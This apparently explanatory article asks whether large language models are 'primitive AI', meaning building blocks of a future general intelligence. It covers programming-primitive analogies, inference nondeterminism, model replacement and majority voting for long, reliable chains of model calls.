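# "Primitive AI": Are Language Models Components of a Future General Intelligence?

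## What does "primitive AI" mean, and what does it claim about language models?

"Primitive AI" is an informal name for a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It comes from an argument about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, among anonymous or pseudonymous users of an online forum. The argument dates from about 2023, because a copy of the thread from July 2025 marks the comments as two years old. Scholars have not adopted the name, but the idea behind it is far more common than the name itself. The idea is that a language model is not a general intelligence, meaning a system that can handle the range of cognitive tasks people handle, but may turn out to be part of one.

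The thread began with *Greetings, People of Earth*, a This American Life radio episode about Microsoft scientists trying to work out whether GPT-4 had something like human intelligence. One commenter thought it plainly did not, and wrote that language models were not intelligent in themselves and that calling them AI was marketing, though they might become a component of real AI. Another answered that GPT-4 was AI, but "a primitive AI and certainly no superintelligence". The first commenter accepted this if "primitive" meant something "akin to programming primitives (int, char, float, etc.)", because language models may be useful components in building an actual general intelligence. The reply was that actual general intelligence was already here, though still a baby, and that there was no reason to think it needed anything more than better computing power.

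The meaning of "primitive" in "primitive AI" shifted from crude to elementary. A primitive boat is crude. It is complete and it floats, but later boats will be better. An integer is primitive in the elementary sense. Programming languages supply integers and characters ready-made, and programmers build larger things out of them, such as operating systems. Integers are not early versions of those larger things. If GPT-4 is primitive in the crude sense, the thing to do is wait for a better version, but if it is primitive in the elementary sense, somebody has to build the rest of the system.

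The elementary sense is also used outside discussions of general intelligence. Chroma, which makes database software for language-model applications, calls AI "a new type of programming primitive" in its developer documentation. Its example is a program that must extract people's names from a passage about Agamemnon, a task that takes some common sense and is very hard to code by hand.

People have proposed other names for systems between narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and general AI. In about 2018, a writer on another forum, who said they had no expertise in AI, chose "artificial expert intelligence" for systems that generalise across a cluster of related tasks but can't do everything. The examples were MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered more than fifty games, and GPT-2, an ancestor of GPT-4. "Broad AI" is vaguer and means only that a system is not narrow. "Prosaic AI" is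 defined by technique and covers systems that developers make by scaling up methods they already know.

"Expert" and "broad" describe what a system can do, and "prosaic" describes how people made it. "Primitive", in the programming sense, describes a role inside something larger, so all four terms could apply to one model. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote about "prosaic AGI", thought it plausible that a large neural network could reproduce fast human cognition and that coupling it to simple mechanisms, such as short- and long-term memory, would give a human-level system. That system would use only prosaic techniques, and the network would be one of its components.

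### How a language model works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for each token that might come next, and a selection rule picks one. That token is added to the text, and the computation runs again. The rule is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Sunehag (2026) points out in *From Grind to Grasp* that fixing the random seed, the inputs and the numerical operations produces the same run every time.

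The scores depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that developers set by training the model. In pre-training, they run the model on books, web pages and source code, and adjust the weights so that the actual next token scores higher. They then train it to follow instructions, reason in steps and use tools. This later training depends on pre-training. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) notes that supervised training works only on a sufficiently large model that has already learned from predicting text.

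After that, the weights normally don't change. What a user types reaches the model only through the context window, which is the text the model can take into account in one call (one run on one input). Models can pick up a pattern from examples in that window. When the text is removed, the model loses whatever it gained from it, unless something outside the model has kept a copy.

The harness, the ordinary software around the model, acts on the model's output. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a failing test. The harness puts the request and a description of the available tools into the context window. The model outputs only text, but that text may name a tool and a file to open with it. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the context and calls the model again. The next output may be a proposed change, which the harness applies before running the test. If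 the test fails, the harness adds the error message to the context and calls the model again. This process changes the file on the computer but not the model's weights.

What "the model" can do therefore depends on what one counts as part of it. Sunehag calls this dividing line the system boundary. A prompt that the harness composed counts as outside help if the boundary includes only the weights, but as the system's own work if it includes the whole workflow. When people claim that a model knows something, they may mean either the weights or the whole workflow, and the claim can be true of one but not the other.

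Two participants in the forum thread, for example, disagreed partly because one was discussing language models and the other was discussing programs built around them. The first quoted the *Encyclopedia Britannica*, which counts learning from experience and using knowledge to manipulate one's environment among the abilities that make up human intelligence, and argued that language models fail the test. SirGolan, a pseudonymous user, conceded that a model alone cannot learn from experience between separate contexts or manipulate anything. But SirGolan maintained that BabyAGI and AgentGPT, two early programs that called a language model in a loop, could do both. These programs may not have done either well.

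These systems have since become much bigger. Sunehag relates that in September 2026 OpenAI reported a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can develop a singularity in finite time with a smooth forcing term. Roughly 10,000 agents, meaning language models running in harnesses that let them act over many steps, exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours to produce the proof. People can agree on every fact in OpenAI's account and still disagree about whether to credit the result to "the model" or to the arrangement of agents.

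### Three claims inside one view

The component view combines three claims, and each could be true while the others are false:

- A language model alone is not enough for general intelligence.
- A language model is useful as a part of one.
- Nobody will build a general intelligence without one.

In the claim of insufficiency, "alone" can reasonably be read to mean that the model has its context window and the loop that feeds its tokens back to it, but no tools, stored files or checking programs. Without that loop, the model is a file of weights on a disk and does nothing. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of how well systems adapt to novelty, argued for the claim in a remark that Willison (2024) reposted. He described a language model as a big curve fitted to a very large dataset, tremendously useful for automating a known task but no good where the task calls for adapting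 to something new. His textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, offers a mechanism in which models that appear to learn a skill from a few examples in the context window are retrieving functions they memorised in training and reapplying them.

The same man made this argument in both places, and the 2024 remark predates models trained to reason at length. The claim also leaves open how much language models lack, and it would be true but not very interesting if they lacked only external storage. In another forum discussion, *Are LLMs sufficient for AI takeoff*, one participant granted that language models may do only part of the "intelligence thing", but cautioned that they might already do a huge portion of it, including planning and search, and might do even more with something as minor as external storage.

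Chroma's program for finding names shows that a language model can be a useful part of ordinary software, which hardly anyone disputes. The component view requires it to be a useful part of a general intelligence, and "part" can mean different things. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) distinguishes two arrangements. In the first, a language model is connected to a tool such as Wolfram Alpha, a program for exact calculation, but still does most of the orchestrating. The paper groups this system with language models. In the second, which it treats as a different kind of system, the language model is one component among several and neither contributes most of the intelligence nor coordinates the rest. The comparison with an integer fits the second arrangement far better, because an integer doesn't run the program that contains it.

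Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, comes close to claiming that nobody will build AGI without a language model, which goes well beyond what the forum commenter said. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that the final AGI systems will need large foundation models as their key component, and that the only debate left in his mind was "are they a key component or the only component?" He merely leans towards thinking that one or two further breakthroughs are needed, in areas such as continual learning and memory. The commenter, by contrast, was sure that the model alone was not intelligent and thought it might be useful. Hassabis's company sells such models, which is a reason to look for support elsewhere.

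*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* argues that language may hold the key to more general AI systems, so that learning language helps make a system intelligent and isn't only a problem for one that already is. Even if this is right, it doesn't show that a future general intelligence will contain a language model, because a different kind of system could also learn from language. Humans show that general intelligence can exist without a large language model, although that doesn't settle what engineers will build.

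### The rival views

On the already-general view, present language models are general intelligences, though imperfect. On the scaling view, giving the same kind of model more computation, data and training will produce general intelligence without new parts. On the replacement view, general intelligence will come from a different kind of system, in which language models play little or no part.

The forum reply about the baby combined the already-general and scaling views, which are compatible, since general intelligence could already exist and still improve with more computing power. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known advocate of the replacement view. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports him arguing that language models succeed because "language is easy", and that they lack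 a world model, an internal representation that a system can use to predict the effects of its own actions. LeCun left Meta to found a company that aims to train such models on video.

The table gives observations that would bear on each view. "Bare model" means a model without tools, stored files or checking programs.

| View | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Removing memory, tools or checkers costs a broadly capable system abilities that newer models do not recover alone; removing the language model cripples it too | A bare model handles the full range of human cognitive tasks, or a general system appears with no language model in it |
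| Already general | A bare model copes with unfamiliar tasks of many kinds roughly as a person would | Whole classes of ordinary human task stay out of its reach, however one words the request |
| Scaling | Known gaps, such as learning on the job, close as developers train more of the same kind of model | The gaps survive several generations of training and close only when someone adds a new kind of part |
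| Replacement | A different kind of system reaches broad ability with little or no help from a language model | Systems centred on a language model plan and act well in unfamiliar physical settings |

A general intelligence with no language model would refute only the claim that language models are indispensable. The other two parts of the component view could still be true, since there may be more than one way to build a general intelligence.

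All of this depends on how demanding one's definition of AGI is, so two people can agree about what a model does and still disagree about whether it falls short. Hassabis requires every human cognitive capability, including the ability to produce a theory of physics on the scale of general relativity or a new genre of art, and he adds physical skill. He finds today's systems "nowhere near" that standard, and it follows almost immediately that a language model alone is not enough. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told Kantrowitz that AGI is under-defined and that he wished everyone could agree we had already "whooshed by" it. Hassabis answered that AGI should not become a marketing term.

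Some spectacular results would do little to decide between the scaling and component views. Kahn reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2026 that AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year. If that happened, the models would almost certainly be running inside harnesses that open files and execute tests, so either view could explain the result. Sunehag advises asking whether the change was in the trained model, the amount of computation it gets, or its access to the products of earlier work. An improvement from new weights in an unchanged harness favours the scaling view, while one from adding a tool or a store of past results to the same weights favours the component view. An improvement from giving the same model more computation is harder to interpret, since the computation might go to longer reasoning within one call or to a harness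 that makes a hundred calls and picks the best answer.

The term "language model" is becoming less precise. Many of these models now take images and sound, and Hassabis speaks of "foundation models", a wider class. He agrees with LeCun that AGI will need a world model, and he sees DeepMind's video generator as a step towards one. He plans eventually to merge video, images and the rest into a single model. If that model could predict the consequences of its actions in the physical world, Hassabis could call it the key component he had always expected, and LeCun could fairly say it was no longer a language model.

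## Does a language model behave like a programming primitive?

The forum commenter's examples of primitives, int, char and float, are data types in C and several related languages. *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, a textbook by Harold Abelson and Gerald Jay Sussman, gives a broader account, in which every powerful programming language has three mechanisms. Primitive expressions represent the simplest things the language deals with. Means of combination build compound elements out of simpler ones, and means of abstraction let a programmer name a compound element and handle it as a unit. The number 5 and the multiplication sign are both primitive expressions. A programmer can combine them into 5 × 5, then define "square" as multiplying any number by itself, and then use "square" as if it were built into the language.

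An operation such as addition takes data in and gives data back. A language model takes text in and gives text back, so it can at most resemble an operation, not a piece of data such as a number. A plus sign would therefore have been a better comparison than the commenter's int.

### Five tests and an example

Addition is easy to build with because programmers can take so much about it for granted. That suggests five tests for anything else that might serve as a primitive operation:

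- Can its user treat it as indivisible?
- Does it have an exact specification, so that for any input there is a fact about what the output should be?
- Does the same input always give the same output?
- Can its output feed further operations?
- Can one implementation replace another?

Some operations that programming languages supply would fail one of these tests. A function that reads the clock returns a new value every time, and the size of an int in C depends on the machine and the compiler. But language manuals document both behaviors, so programmers know what they can't rely on.

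Chroma's Agamemnon problem is a good test case. Suppose a programmer writes a function, `people_named`, that takes a paragraph and returns a list of the people named in it. Its code adds a fixed instruction to the paragraph, sends both to a language model and converts the reply into a list. The result is typed, meaning the programmer has declared that it must be a list of strings. Given a paragraph in which Agamemnon quarrels with Achilles outside Troy while Ajax looks on, the function should return Agamemnon, Achilles and Ajax, but not Troy.

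### What the caller can ignore

`people_named` can still pass the test of indivisibility even though the model inside it has billions of weights. Addition has parts too, since a processor performs it with many logic gates, but a programmer who adds two numbers never deals with the gates. Abelson and Sussman write in their preface that good programmers know "what they need not understand at any moment". In their section on black-box abstraction, they explain that someone who uses `square` to define another procedure cares that it computes the square and can leave the details for later.

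Someone who only calls `people_named` is in that position, but the person who writes it isn't, because small changes in the instruction can change the result. Programmers don't have to test different wordings when they use an operator like addition. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* how their company, Verint, replaced the model in a customer-service product. In one experiment, they put the key instructions in capital letters. Accuracy may have improved slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error.

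DSPy, a programming framework that began at Stanford, attempts to hide the wording of prompts from the programmer. Instead of a prompt, the programmer writes a signature, such as `paragraph -> names`, which specifies the input and output. Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023) explain in *DSPy* that a compiler then determines how to prompt the model. It runs the program on a few training examples, keeps the runs that score well on a measure the programmer has chosen, and puts them into later prompts as demonstrations. The programmer can also swap the basic module for one that makes the model reason step by step, without changing the rest of the program.

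With GPT-3.5, this raised the score of a simple program for mathematical word problems from 33% to 82%. The result is a success for DSPy, but it weakens the analogy because the model stayed the same, and an adder's accuracy doesn't depend on how well the user phrases the sum. Khattab and colleagues themselves compare their modules to the layers of a neural network, which is a closer comparison than the one with integers because developers can also combine layers freely but have to train them before they are useful.

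### What the right answer is

The specification test is harder for `people_named`. It is unclear whether "people" includes Zeus, or whether calling Agamemnon "son of Atreus" names Atreus. The *Iliad* also has two warriors called Ajax, so the list for a paragraph about both might need to include "Ajax" once or twice. The programmer can settle each of these questions in the instruction, but other paragraphs will raise new ones.

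In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) distinguish a description of what a task should accomplish from a description of how to verify the result. "Solve x³ − x = 0" supplies both, because anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. They argue that engineers need such specifications to divide a system into parts, reuse those parts and find the faulty one. They add that prompts in ordinary language are usually too ambiguous to serve as specifications.

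Declaring a type helps less than it seems to, because a type mostly describes the syntax of an answer rather than its meaning. Stoica and colleagues make this point about "structured outputs", a feature from OpenAI and other companies that forces the model's text into a declared format. A list containing only "Troy" is a valid list of strings even if the paragraph contains other names. The programmer can also check that every returned name occurs in the paragraph, which would catch an invented name but not an omission. *DSPy Assertions* (2023) adds checks of this kind to DSPy, where a failed check can trigger another attempt. The paper calls the checks "first-class primitives", and the term fits them better than it fits the model call, because a check for whether one string contains another is exact.

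An exact specification of `people_named` would be a complete rule for recognising names, which a programmer could turn into ordinary code without using a model. Some tasks can be specified exactly even when nobody has a rule for doing them. For example, a mathematician may have no recipe for finding a proof but still have an exact procedure for checking one. But for names, summaries and most other everyday uses of language, people use a model because no exact rule exists, so better engineering won't supply one.

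### Building with the output

`people_named` does best on the test of whether other operations can use its output. It returns an ordinary list of strings, which a program can sort, count or loop over, making another model call for each name. Even without types, a model takes in text and returns text, so one call can always use the output of another, although errors can build up along a chain of calls.

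Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) named these arrangements "compound AI systems" in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, a post from Berkeley's AI laboratory. A compound AI system tackles a task with several interacting components, which may be repeated model calls, search tools or other programs. In Google's AlphaGeometry, a language model suggests constructions for a geometry problem and a symbolic engine deduces what follows from them. The definition also covers a system whose only AI component is one model called many times. For example, Google's Gemini scored 83.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, when given five worked examples, and 90.04% when the software collected 32 reasoned answers and took the most common one, provided enough of them agreed.

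The post also describes a complication that integers don't have, which is that components like these combine better once someone has fitted them to each other. In a system that answers questions by searching documents, for example, the developer would ideally tune the model to write queries that suit the search tool, and tune the search tool to return passages that suit the model. Zaharia co-wrote the post, the DSPy paper and *Specifications*, and the post draws on figures from his colleagues at Databricks, which sells software for building such systems. Agreement among the three works is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from separate groups.

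### Why the same input can give different outputs

Setting a model's "temperature" to zero removes the randomness from its choice of tokens by always selecting the highest-scoring one, but `people_named` may still return different lists for the same paragraph. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B, a model with downloadable weights, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

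The cause is that computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch. He and colleagues found that when a language model runs, the order of addition varies with the size of the batch, and not, as many people had assumed, because the thousands of small calculations on a graphics chip finish at unpredictable times. The answer to one person's question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on different text.

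Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, object that people take temperature-zero output for "a reproducible primitive". They ran a very small model on inputs one at a time and then in batches of 32. Its preferred token differed at 62 of the 32,640 points they compared (0.19%), always where the top two scores were almost tied. One changed token can alter the rest of a long answer. In their experiments on mathematical word problems, 53.8% of answers differed somewhere between the two conditions before they retrained the model to reduce the problem, and 38.1% did afterwards. A short list of names has far fewer tokens where this could happen. `people_named` would probably return the same list for an easy paragraph but vary on doubtful cases, such as whether to include Zeus.

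Engineers can remove this variation if they accept slower processing. When He and colleagues used calculations whose order doesn't depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of their two versions. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is "a *tractable engineering problem*" and not a fundamental limit. It gives the loss of throughput as 61.5%, but that figure appears to be the increase in running time. On those timings, throughput fell by about 38%. Someone who rents a model over the internet usually can't choose to make this tradeoff. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that outputs still diverged, though rarely, across thousands of requests to OpenAI's service with the random seed fixed.

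*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes removing the variation, and its subtitle says that deterministic inference "kills". Variation does help a program that generates many attempts at a problem and keeps the best one. But that program can get its variation from a recorded random seed and still repeat any output exactly, as long as the server also keeps the arithmetic the same. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) treats keeping the arithmetic the same as a separate task from setting the seed.

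Fixing the arithmetic so that a model always gives the same output for the same input would not make it consistent across rewordings. An exact rule guarantees that 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 give the same result, but a perfectly repeatable model might return three names for one paragraph and two for a light rewording of it. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on simple economic decisions, described in dozens of ways that left the payoffs unchanged. For many combinations of model and problem, behaviour under one description did not reliably predict behaviour under another.

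### Replacing one model with another

Abelson and Sussman consider any procedure that computes the square as good as any other. Companies that build products on models from outside suppliers regularly find out whether the same is true of models, because the suppliers retire them and the companies have to switch to replacements. At Verint this has happened about every 12 months.

Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) report in *Prompt Migration* on a search product from their company, Tursio, that makes an average of 33 model calls per query. In one task, similar to `people_named`, the model reads a question and extracts the conditions for a database search. With the prompts unchanged, the product passed 100% of its tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Among other errors, the newer models misread a column called TIMES_LATE as being about time, and GPT-4.5-preview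 sometimes returned remarks such as "could not find" where the program expected data. Rewriting the prompts raised GPT-4.1's score to 100%. The old model's perfect score means little, since Tursio had spent about two years fitting its prompts to that model. Even so, 98% is a poor result for a supposedly interchangeable part, since a new processor that got one addition in fifty wrong would be unacceptable.

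Verint had an easier time replacing Claude 3 Haiku. Casey and colleagues considered 11 models and dropped two because they could not keep to the required output format. Qwen3-32B had similar trouble until the team added correctly formatted examples to the prompt. It then did better than the old model by an estimated 10 percentage points on the company's own test questions and became the main replacement. Adapting the prompt further for another candidate, Nova 2 Lite, produced no clear gain, and the team concluded that the original prompt carried over "surprisingly well".

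*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found both patterns in one experiment, which cut prompts to a minimum for each of six models and then tried them on the other five. The prompt made for Google's gemma-2-9b-it worked on all the others, with an average score of 96.7%, while the one made for Qwen-2.5-32b worked on none. So a programmer can usually replace the model inside `people_named`, but has to test the function to know whether it still works. The function may also work better with the new model, which is another difference from arithmetic, since a new processor may add faster but can't make correct sums more correct.

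### The natural language computer

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, proposes a different computing analogy in *Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers* (2023). He compares the model to a processor, the context window to working memory, and an external store of text to a disk. Plugins that reach the outside world correspond to device drivers, and the code that chains model calls together corresponds to a program. He counts one call, producing about 100 tokens, as one "natural language operation". He estimates that GPT-4 performed roughly one of these per second, while an ordinary processor performs billions of operations per second, but he adds that a single natural language operation does much more.

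Millidge also lists ways the comparison fails. Natural language operations are slow, expensive, unreliable, underspecified and non-deterministic. His example is summarising, since a text has many valid summaries and nobody can say which is optimal. A processor has a fixed set of instructions, while a model will attempt any instruction someone can phrase. Engineers can build every digital circuit from one simple element, the NAND gate, but nobody has found an equivalent for language tasks or knows whether one exists. He thought the operations would have to become much more reliable before programmers could build many layers on top of them.

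Some of these limits have eased since 2023. When Millidge wrote, GPT-4 had a working memory of 8,000 tokens, which reminded him of a Commodore 64. Two years later, GPT-4.1 could take up to a million. Millidge blamed the non-determinism on optimisations in the graphics-chip software, and Horace He and colleagues have since found a more specific cause and a remedy. Underspecification remains because it comes from the tasks.

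Millidge uses the word "primitive" for summarising, which is a task, and treats the model as the hardware that carries it out. This distinction partly repairs the forum commenter's analogy between GPT-4 and a plus sign. GPT-4 is a poor match because it has no single job, but a call to GPT-4 with a fixed instruction does have one. Programmers name, test and build with calls such as `people_named`, rather than with the model itself.

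### Processor, library function or engine

The processor comparison accounts for the model's generality and the enormous cost of making one. But a processor contributes no facts. It can't separate people from cities in the paragraph about Troy until someone supplies a program to do so, whereas a language model comes with most of what the task needs. The comparison also fits agents badly, because a processor follows its program, while the model's output in an agent often determines which tool the harness runs.

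`people_named` is more like a library function, which is ready-made code that a programmer calls without having written it. Library functions can be large and imperfect, and their maintainers change and retire them, so anyone who has maintained software for long would recognize Tursio's problems. But the comparison holds only while the model's instruction is fixed. Given a different instruction, the same model will translate the paragraph or write a sequel, whereas a library function does the job its author gave it.

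The model itself is probably more like an engine than a programming primitive. Stoica and colleagues list engines as components alongside wheels, processors and software libraries, but an engine supplies much more of what a car does than a wheel does. An operating system built out of integers and additions gets all of its abilities from how they are arranged. In `people_named`, nearly all the ability comes from the model, and the arrangement is a few lines of code. Calling a language model a component therefore leaves open whether it would supply 5% or 95% of a general intelligence, and the word "primitive" wrongly suggests the smaller share.

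Abelson and Sussman's other two mechanisms, combination and abstraction, apply much better to language models. Programmers can combine model calls with each other and with ordinary code, and they can name a combination and use it as a unit. But they can't chain millions of model calls without checking any of them, as they can with additions, so they also have to build the checks.

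## Can a reliable system be built from unreliable model calls?

Model calls fail much more often than additions do, and Yann LeCun has objected that long chains of them will therefore be unreliable. If each step succeeds with probability p, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

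Under the same formula, small improvements in per-step accuracy are very valuable, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. At 99% accuracy per step, a chain of 69 steps has an even chance of success. At 99.9%, the chain can be 693 steps long with the same chance, although a test of single questions would show a gain of less than one percentage point. Sinha and colleagues also found that models fail at long tasks even when given a correct plan, so part of the problem is carrying out the plan.

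### When errors compound

The formula is right only if every step is essential, mistakes go uncorrected, and failures at different steps are independent. Real tasks often break all of these conditions. An agent that reads ten articles and misreads one may still reach the right answer. A coding assistant can run a test, see it fail and fix its mistake. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) attributes models' growing ability to finish long tasks mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

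If the steps are not independent, pⁿ can be too low or too high. A model that misinterprets the request at the start will probably get many later steps wrong too, so failures cluster in a few bad runs and more runs succeed than pⁿ predicts. But when a model does a long task in a single call, its output tends to become less reliable as the text it has already produced grows. p then falls during the task, and pⁿ calculated from its starting value overestimates the chance of success.

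### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable computer from parts that sometimes misfire. The machine does each operation several times and passes on the majority result, so errors don't build up from one stage to the next. Ferreira (2026), in *Cognitive Cells*, applies this to language models and gives the main condition, that a correcting stage must make fewer errors than have built up since the last one. Von Neumann had to allow for misfires in the parts that took the majority too, but with language models ordinary code can count the votes, so at least that step is reliable.

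Suppose a program makes three calls for each step instead of one and takes the majority answer. If each call is wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least two calls are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. A chain of 100 steps then succeeds about 97% of the time instead of 37%, but the program makes three times as many calls.

Ordinary computers depend on error correction too. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) notes that bits get lost and flipped all the time, and that error correction lets programmers ignore this. Integers are therefore reliable partly because engineers made them so. If engineers could make model calls reliable as well, that would partly answer Millidge's point that layers of abstraction need a reliable base.

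### A million moves without a mistake

Even with majority votes of three, which leave an error rate of 0.03% per step, a chain of 10,000 steps would succeed only about 5% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues, from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, wanted to complete more than a million steps with no errors.

The task was Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier experiments, models had to write out the full list of moves, and their success rate fell to zero beyond five or six disks.

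Meyerson and colleagues split the task into single moves. Each call received a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. Software then passed that move and position to a new call, without the rest of the history. For each move, the software collected answers until one had three more votes than any other.

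Before counting the answers, the software also discarded any that ran past 750 tokens or had the wrong format, because the team had noticed that when a model's reasoning goes wrong, it tends to write too much or break the required format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

The system solved the puzzle without a wrong move, using gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, made fewer errors per move, but the team calculated that gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models it considered. The downloadable gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but the service that ran it was less reliable. At three answers per move, the system made more than 3.1 million calls to solve a puzzle that a few lines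 of ordinary code could have solved. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they were testing whether a system of model calls could keep going for that long.

### How large a lead is enough

The voting rule is an instance of the gambler's ruin, a problem about two players who bet until one of them is broke. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and goes to one particular wrong answer with probability 1 − p. This assumption is pessimistic, because wrong votes spread over several answers would be easier to outvote.

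Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. If it contains j wrong votes, it must contain j + k right ones, so its probability is pʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʲ. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The wrong answer wins this mirror-image sequence by k votes, and the probability is pʲ(1 − p)ʲ⁺ᵏ. Dividing one by the other shows that the original sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image, whatever the value of j. Every sequence that the right answer wins has a mirror image that it loses, so the right answer is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely to win overall. The voting is certain to end eventually, so the two chances add up to 1, and the right answer wins with probability

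pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 moves. A puzzle with 1,048,575 moves would therefore contain about one wrong move on average, and the system would complete it only 34% of the time. With k = 4, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million moves. The table gives the chance of completing the puzzle for two values of p.

| Required lead (k) | No errors if p = 0.99 | No errors if p = 0.999 |
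|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 2 | practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

Meyerson and colleagues could use a lead of three because their model's error rate was about one in 1,000, not one in 100.

The extra reliability takes few extra votes. At p = 0.99, raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong result about 99 times rarer, so a task 99 times longer needs a lead only one vote larger at each step. A required lead of k takes an average of about k/(2p − 1) votes per step, or 4.1 when k is 4.

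But this works only if the steps are small. The more moves a call has to produce, the less likely the whole list is to be right, and the more attempts the software needs before enough correct lists agree. By the paper's cost formula, with a 99% chance of getting each move right and a 95% target for the whole task, giving each call 100 moves would roughly double the cost, and giving it 1,000 would multiply the cost by more than 10,000. Errors still compound within a call, so the system checks after every move.

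### Mistakes that copies share

Voting amplifies the model's most likely answer, so it reduces accuracy when that answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the right answer wins a lead-by-three vote only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that further. In a long chain where every step must be right, one such step is enough to ruin the result.

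The Hanoi experiment came closer to this problem than its perfect score suggests. In a preliminary test, the team ran the same 10,000 moves twice, and no move went wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than the one or two expected if errors were independent. One move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding badly formatted answers instead of repairing them removed some of these shared errors, and Meyerson and colleagues think this may be critical for long tasks. They found no apparent reason why a few moves were much harder than others that looked similar.

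Ferreira compares copies of a model to voltmeters from one factory. Averaging many readings removes the random noise, but if the factory calibrated every meter wrongly, the average will be wrong too. He measures how much error the copies share with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if they succeed or fail independently and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. By a standard formula from survey statistics, N copies count as only about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. Adding more copies can't raise this number above 1/ρ.

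In his arithmetic tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.58, so 64 copies were equivalent to about 1.7 independent voters. A model with 3 billion parameters was slightly more accurate, at 43% against 37%, but its correlation was 0.92, so 64 copies were equivalent to barely more than one. At temperature zero, all the copies gave identical answers, so the correlation was 1.

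Voting is therefore useful because a model call, unlike an addition, can give a different answer each time. When Ferreira raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.3, the correlation fell from about 0.82 to 0.37. At the highest setting, single answers were right 47% of the time and the vote 63%, because the wrong answers were scattered and the right one could win without a majority. His formula assumes that all wrong answers are the same, so it understates how much voting can help on questions with many possible wrong answers.

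Letting the copies talk to each other didn't help. Ferreira tried a debate, a shared blackboard and a chain in which each copy revised the last one's answer. All three scored 50%, against 52% for a plain vote with the same amount of compute, a difference well within the margin of error. The results come from a single-author preprint that used very small models and, for this comparison, 60 questions, so they may not hold for the models companies now build products on.

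Polling different models may help less than one would hope, because they can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate. A model used to judge another model's work may therefore miss the errors they share. Meyerson and colleagues also suggest rewording the prompt for each vote, which might help when the mistake came from a particular wording rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

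### Tasks that nobody can split or check

Towers of Hanoi is an unusually convenient test. The researchers knew the number of moves and the correct move at each step, and they put a working strategy in the prompt. Knowing the correct moves let them estimate the error rate with little computation and choose k before the main run. They tested only what they call "execution", which is following a given strategy, and not the "insight" needed to find one.

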